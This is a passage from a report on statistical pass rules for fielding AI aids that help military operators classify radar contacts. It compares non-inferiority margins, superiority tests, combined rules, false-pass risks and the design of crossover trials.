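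The two-step method may give no usable margin for the civilian error. If operators mislabel 5 percent of civilians both with and without the current aid, the aid does not reduce that error, so the largest margin the method allows is zero. Side effects in medicine are a closer parallel, and the European draft bases their margin on how much added risk would be acceptable. Officials would similarly decide how many more misidentified civilians they could justify. If they could justify none, the aid being tested would have to pass a superiority test on that error.

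Tight limits require a lot of data. To rule out a 1-point rise from a 5 percent error rate, testers need about 7,500 civilian contacts in each arm for an 80 percent chance of passing an aid that is no worse. A 3-point limit on missed hostile contacts requires about 4,000 hostile contacts. Few live exercises could provide that many, so most would have to come from recordings or simulation. If those can't provide enough either, officials should follow the European draft's advice and admit that the trial can't show that the aid stays within the limit, instead of choosing a margin to fit the budget.

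No single group should set all of these numbers. Statisticians at the service's test agency can estimate what the current aid adds. Commanders and operators can best judge how many more missed threats a unit could survive, much as the European Medicines Agency recommends consulting medical experts and patient representatives. Officials accountable for civilian harm should set the limit on misidentified civilians, with legal advice, because a unit under attack may tolerate more of these errors than its government would. The developer and the programme office should supply evidence but not choose the margin, because they benefit from a wider one, which makes the trial cheaper and easier to pass.

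In the United States, the programme's working group could propose the margins. If the programme is on the Pentagon test office's list, that office could review them before approving the test plan. The plan should state each margin as a consequence, such as "up to 30 more missed attackers per 1,000", so whoever signs it knows what loss they are accepting.

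## Which aids each rule would field

To make the pass rules easier to compare, the example below applies all of them to the same four aids, which help operators classify radar contacts. Each score is the percentage of contacts classified correctly. The scores are invented and have no sampling error, as if the trial were unlimited in size.

Two people now handle each radar feed. They score 78 unaided and 84 with the equipment in service. Aids A, B and D also need two operators, but aid C needs only one.

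| Aid | Algorithm alone | Aided crew | Beat the unaided operator (78) | Beat the legacy-equipped crew (84) | Beat both the unaided operator and the algorithm alone | No more than 3 points below the legacy-equipped crew | Reach a fixed 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 88 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| B | 75 | 86 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| C (half the crew) | 80 | 83 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
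| D | 70 | 80 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |

If the only requirement is to beat the unaided operator, aid D passes. A unit that gave up its present equipment for aid D would drop from 84 to 80 and make 40 more errors in every 1,000 contacts.

Also requiring the crew to beat the algorithm gives the strangest result, because aid A fails although its crews make the fewest errors, and aid D passes although its crews make the most. This happens because aid A's software is excellent and aid D's is poor. If the force may not use aid A's software without a human, rejecting the aid leaves the crew at 84 instead of 88.

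Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, defend this rule for organisations that could use the human or the AI alone instead of the team. They reanalysed 8,723 readings of chest X-rays and possible melanomas in six settings. In all six, clinicians with AI scored higher than clinicians alone but lower than the AI alone, so all six aids resemble aid A. In two settings, the gain over clinicians alone was too small to rule out chance. A coding benchmark in the same paper is more like aid D. The AI agent alone passed 0.67 percent of the tasks, people alone passed 18.89 percent, and the two together passed 31.11 percent. The coding agent would pass this rule and the clinical aids would fail it, largely because the coding agent solved so little alone.

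Only the non-inferiority rule would field aid C but not aid D. Aid C's crew is half the size of the present crew and 1 percentage point less accurate. If each feed has 100 contacts, two people now watch one feed and classify 84 contacts correctly. With aid C, they could each watch a separate feed and classify 166 contacts correctly in total.

The legacy-equipped crew and the fixed requirement give the same results here only because the requirement of 85 happens to be just above the crew's score of 84. If harder contacts lowered every score by 5 points, no aid would reach 85, and if easier ones raised every score by 5, all four would.

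The choice of rule matters less if the force will buy only one aid and picks the one whose crew scores highest among those that pass. It would then buy aid A under four of the rules and aid B under the rule that includes the algorithm, and the two crews' scores differ by 2 points.

A real trial would also have sampling error, and these differences are small. With 400 independent judgments in each arm, aid A would have about a 37 percent chance of proving its gain over the legacy-equipped crew, and aid B about 12 percent. Aid C would have about a 12 percent chance of passing the non-inferiority test. Raising those chances to 80 percent would take about 1,200 judgments in each arm for aid A, 5,000 for aid B and 5,400 for aid C. A force that runs small trials will therefore reject most aids like B and C, even when their true performance meets the rule.

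### How developers may respond to each rule

Pass rules also influence what developers work on. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks steer AI research, and that comparing AI alone with people alone steers it towards replacing people. It is a position paper and doesn't measure this effect, but defence developers have similar incentives.

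When an aid has to beat unaided operators, its developer benefits if those operators perform poorly. Suppose the unaided operators lose their map display and their score falls from 78 to 70. Aid D's gain then grows from 2 points to 10, though the aid itself hasn't improved. Testers can prevent this by choosing the operators and their workstation themselves.

If the comparator is the legacy-equipped crew, the developer may prefer an old version of the equipment, or a crew that is out of practice with it. The rule can also discourage early trials. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), which advises the US Air Force, acknowledges that early AI models often perform worse than the non-AI systems they are meant to replace. A developer whose first version scores 80 may hide it from testers, even if a year of work with real crews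 would bring it to 88. Officials can make this less likely by applying the rule only when they decide whether to field the aid, and by using earlier trials to guide the design.

A fixed requirement gives the developer a reason to argue for a low number and easy scenarios. It also gives no reward for improving from 85 to 90.

Under any of these rules the crew's score decides the result, but developers may still spend most of their effort on the algorithm. They can rescore software on recordings overnight, whereas a new crew score requires people, training and a simulator. Better software doesn't always make a better team. Kulveit and colleagues cite research in which maximising the AI's accuracy could make the team less effective, because people struggled to predict a complex model's behaviour. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) combined specialised models that were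 each less accurate than a standard model, and the simulated team did better with the combination. A computer model decided when the human deferred to the AI, so the result still needs a test with real operators.

Requiring the crew to beat the algorithm gives developers a reason to improve the operator's part of the work, but also a reason to lower the algorithm's own score. Aid A would pass if its developer lowered that score from 92 to 87 and the crew stayed at 88. Scoring the algorithm at its best setting prevents the simplest way to do this. Testers should also choose the tasks, because a developer could propose ones that the algorithm can't finish without help.

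Aid A's developer could instead cut the human's role. If the software's answer became final unless the operator objected within three seconds, the crew's score might rise from 88 towards 92. That would help aid A against the legacy-equipped crew or a fixed requirement, but the operator would have little chance to catch a serious mistake. An aid that goes far in this direction needs testing as an autonomous system. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the problems of removing or greatly reducing human operators' involvement.

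Under a non-inferiority rule, a developer can give up accuracy within the margin to gain something else. Aid C is 2 points above the limit of 81. Its developer could give up those points by assigning each operator more feeds or choosing a cheaper sensor, and the aid would still be eligible to pass. Officials who don't want that trade should say beforehand which benefits they will accept in return for lost accuracy.

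### Combined rules and false passes

Officials can combine several tests, but they have to state whether an aid must pass all of them or only one. The National Academies committee considered a human-AI team successful at a basic level if it outperforms people without AI, AI without people, or an earlier version of the same team. This could mean any one of the three or all of them. Only aid B passes if an aid must beat all three and the legacy equipment counts as the earlier version. If beating any one is enough, all four aids pass.

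The table gives the highest chance of a false pass when each test has a 2.5 percent risk of error. The last three rows assume that the aid has no effect and that the measures are independent.

| Combined rule | Chance of a false pass |
|---|---|
| No material loss on errors, and a proven gain in time | 2.5% |
| No material loss on errors, then a proven gain on errors | 2.5% |
| No material loss on errors, and a limit on serious errors | 2.5% |
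| A proven gain on either errors or time | About 5% |
| A proven gain on any of three measures | About 7% |
| A proven gain on any of ten measures | About 22% |

**No material loss on errors, and a proven gain in time.** Suppose an aid saves time but makes the crew 3 points less accurate, which is the margin. It will pass the time test but has only a 2.5 percent chance of passing the accuracy test, so its chance of passing both is at most 2.5 percent. Statisticians call a requirement to pass both tests an intersection-union test, and Khosravi and Huo use the same reasoning for a team that has to beat both the human and the AI.

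This protection makes good aids more likely to be rejected, because they have more ways to fail. The FDA suggests giving each of two tests about a 90 percent chance of success, so that a good drug has at least an 80 percent chance of passing both. It does not let companies offset the lost power by accepting a higher risk of error on each test. Officials should also avoid adding requirements, because a good aid with an 80 percent chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass all five only about a third of the time.

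Some benefits need no statistical test. The European Medicines Agency distinguishes advantages that are clear before a trial, such as a drug that is easier to take, from those that need data, such as lower toxicity. Aid C's smaller crew is clear from the design, provided only one person operates it throughout the trial. If its sponsor also promises faster decisions, the trial has to show them.

**Testers can check first for no material loss and then for a gain**, using the same confidence interval for both. FDA accepts this sequence without an adjustment for multiple tests when a trial has one main measure and was planned as a non-inferiority trial. With a second measure, the order of the tests matters. Testers might plan to check accuracy for non-inferiority, then time for a gain, then accuracy for a gain, and stop at the first failure. If they instead tested both time and accuracy for a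 gain and claimed whichever succeeded, the chance of a false claim would rise towards 5 percent.

Testing for superiority first and non-inferiority second is dangerous if nobody set a margin beforehand. Suppose aid B scores 86 and the legacy-equipped crew 84, with 400 judgments each. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.9 points worse to 6.9 points better, so aid B fails the superiority test. Its sponsor could then propose a 3-point margin and declare the aid non-inferior. If the interval had started at 4.5 points worse, the sponsor could have proposed a 5-point margin instead. The chance of a false pass can't be bounded when someone picks the margin to fit the result, and the FDA does not accept such a finding.

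**A limit on serious errors** is another test that the aid must pass, so adding it can't make a false pass more likely. It can reject a crew with a high overall score. If aid A's crews made 12 errors per 100 contacts, including three attacks on friendly aircraft, and the legacy-equipped crew made 16 errors, none of them that serious, officials might well prefer the legacy-equipped crew.

It is hard to show that the error is rare enough. To rule out a true rate of 1 percent or more, testers need 368 independent planted cases with no serious errors. Even an aid with a true rate of 0.1 percent would fail that test about 31 percent of the time. If testers use 555 cases and allow one error, they have the same protection against a bad aid, and the aid with the 0.1 percent rate fails only about 11 percent of the time. A trial with 50 cases and no serious errors is much weaker evidence, since an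 aid with a 3 percent error rate would produce that result more than one time in five.

When serious events are too rare to test separately, drug companies often combine them with more common events in a single score. The FDA warns that such a score can improve while the most important event gets worse, and recommends examining each component. This is another reason to score wrong attacks separately from minor labelling errors.

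**A gain on any one of several measures.** If officials would accept either better accuracy or faster decisions, they can keep the total risk of passing a useless aid at 2.5 percent by allowing 1.25 percent on each measure. The same arithmetic applies when testers look for a gain in any of several types of terrain, on any of several days, or from any of several competing aids. If four useless aids each take a separate superiority test with a 2.5 percent risk, the chance that at least one passes is nearly 10 percent.

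### Scoring all four conditions on matched scenarios

A trial can answer all these questions at once if testers score the unaided operator, the legacy-equipped crew, the aided crew and the algorithm alone on the same scenarios. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* similarly kept customer demand and deliveries identical for every method. People in its "human-only" arm already received recommendations from a conventional ordering program, so they were closer to a legacy-equipped crew than to an unaided operator. A military trial should keep those two conditions separate.

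Because no crew should see the same recording twice, testers need three sets of recordings, X, Y and Z, with a similar mix of easy and hard contacts. Each crew works in all three human conditions, with a different set each time:

| Crews | First session | Second session | Third session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Unaided, set X | Legacy equipment, set Y | New aid, set Z |
| Group 2 | Legacy equipment, set Z | New aid, set X | Unaided, set Y |
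| Group 3 | New aid, set Y | Unaided, set Z | Legacy equipment, set X |

Every condition appears once in each session and once with each set, so neither practice nor an easy set favours one condition. But crews may carry what they learn in one condition over to the next, and the new aid never comes directly after the unaided session. Adding three groups that follow the same rows from right to left corrects this imbalance. Testers then run the algorithm alone on all three sets.

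Suppose 12 crews of two take part, two crews for each of the six orders. A session lasts four hours and includes 100 scored contacts, and each person needs 40 hours of training on the new aid. The trial then takes:

- 288 person-hours for the sessions (24 people × 3 sessions × 4 hours)
- 960 person-hours for the training (24 people × 40 hours)
- no crew time for the algorithm alone

Dropping the unaided condition would save only 96 of the 1,248 hours, or about 8 percent. It is worth keeping, since without it testers could not tell whether a crew that beats the old equipment does so because of the aid. If the trial is of aid C, testers should draw lots to decide which member of each pair operates it, or the better operator may always get the job.

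Twelve crews provide 1,200 judgments in each condition. If the judgments were independent, the trial would have about an 80 percent chance of proving aid A's gain over the legacy-equipped crew, but only about a 28 percent chance of proving aid B's. With 48 crews, the chance for aid B would rise to 78 percent, but the trial would take almost 5,000 person-hours. Giving 12 crews four times as many contacts instead would save training time but provide less information, because judgments by the same crew tend to be alike.

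Khosravi and Huo propose a way to spend less on the comparison arms. Testers first run a small pilot in which every condition handles the same tasks, and use it to build a formula that predicts how unaided operators would do on a given task. In the main trial the aided crews handle every task, but unaided crews repeat only a random sample. The estimate is

gain = aided score - predicted unaided score - (actual - predicted unaided score in the sample).

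If the aided crew scores 86 and the formula predicts 80 for unaided operators, but unaided operators in the sample score 2 points below the prediction, the corrected unaided score is 78 and the gain is 8 points. Tasks less likely to be sampled count for more in the correction, so a task with a one in five chance counts five times. Correcting the prediction this way keeps the estimated gain unbiased even if the formula is poor, although a poor formula makes the estimate less precise.

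The method samples more heavily where the formula predicts badly, where the comparison is close, and where tasks take little crew time. Other things being equal, a task that takes four times as long is half as likely to be repeated. In simulations where one comparison was much closer than the other, a team that truly beat both alternatives passed 77 percent of the time, against 65 percent with a standard sampling method that used the same amount of crew time. When the two comparisons were equally close, it passed 39 percent of the time with the new method and 44 percent with the standard one. The new method's guarantee against false passes also assumes that tasks are independent, so a military trial with a dozen crews would need a version that allows for similar judgments within a crew.

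Few software updates justify a full trial. Kulveit and colleagues suggest testing the AI alone for basic screening, using simulated users while the design is changing quickly, and keeping real participants for systems close to deployment. They caution that simulated users probably understate fatigue, emotion and bias, which matter greatly in a military crew. A programme could follow this sequence and run the four-condition trial only on the version it intends to field.

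### What to fix before the trial

The National Academies committee found in 2023 that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for choosing measures of how well people and systems work together. Each test plan therefore has to define its own. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that programme offices keep revising the key measures with testers and operators as the system and the mission develop. That is sensible during development, but the revisions have to stop before the trial that decides on fielding. By then the plan should state:

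- which alternatives the force could actually field, and therefore which comparator decides the result
- what the unaided workstation includes, and the exact version of the legacy equipment
- the size of each crew and its hours of training in each condition
- the software version and its sensitivity setting, with a separate best setting for the algorithm alone
- the scenarios, and who chose them
- the deciding measure, the margin, the confidence level and the order of the tests
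- what counts as a serious error, how many cases testers will plant, and how many errors they will allow
- the number of crews, and how analysts will treat crews that drop out or switch off the aid.

The plan also has to define the operator's job. In a simulation of route planning under threat from roadside bombs, Singh (2025) distinguished a human approver, who can override the one route that the AI recommends, from a human selector, who chooses among several. Both arrangements are "human-AI teams", but a pass for one is weak evidence that the other would pass.

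In drug trials, FDA advises against changing the analysis plan once anyone has learned which patients received which treatment. Military testers usually know from the start which crew has the aid, so they should file the plan with someone outside the programme before the first scored run. If the developer has to change the software during the trial, for instance to fix a security flaw, analysts should report the runs before and after the change separately and treat the later version as a new aid until they show that the change made no material difference.
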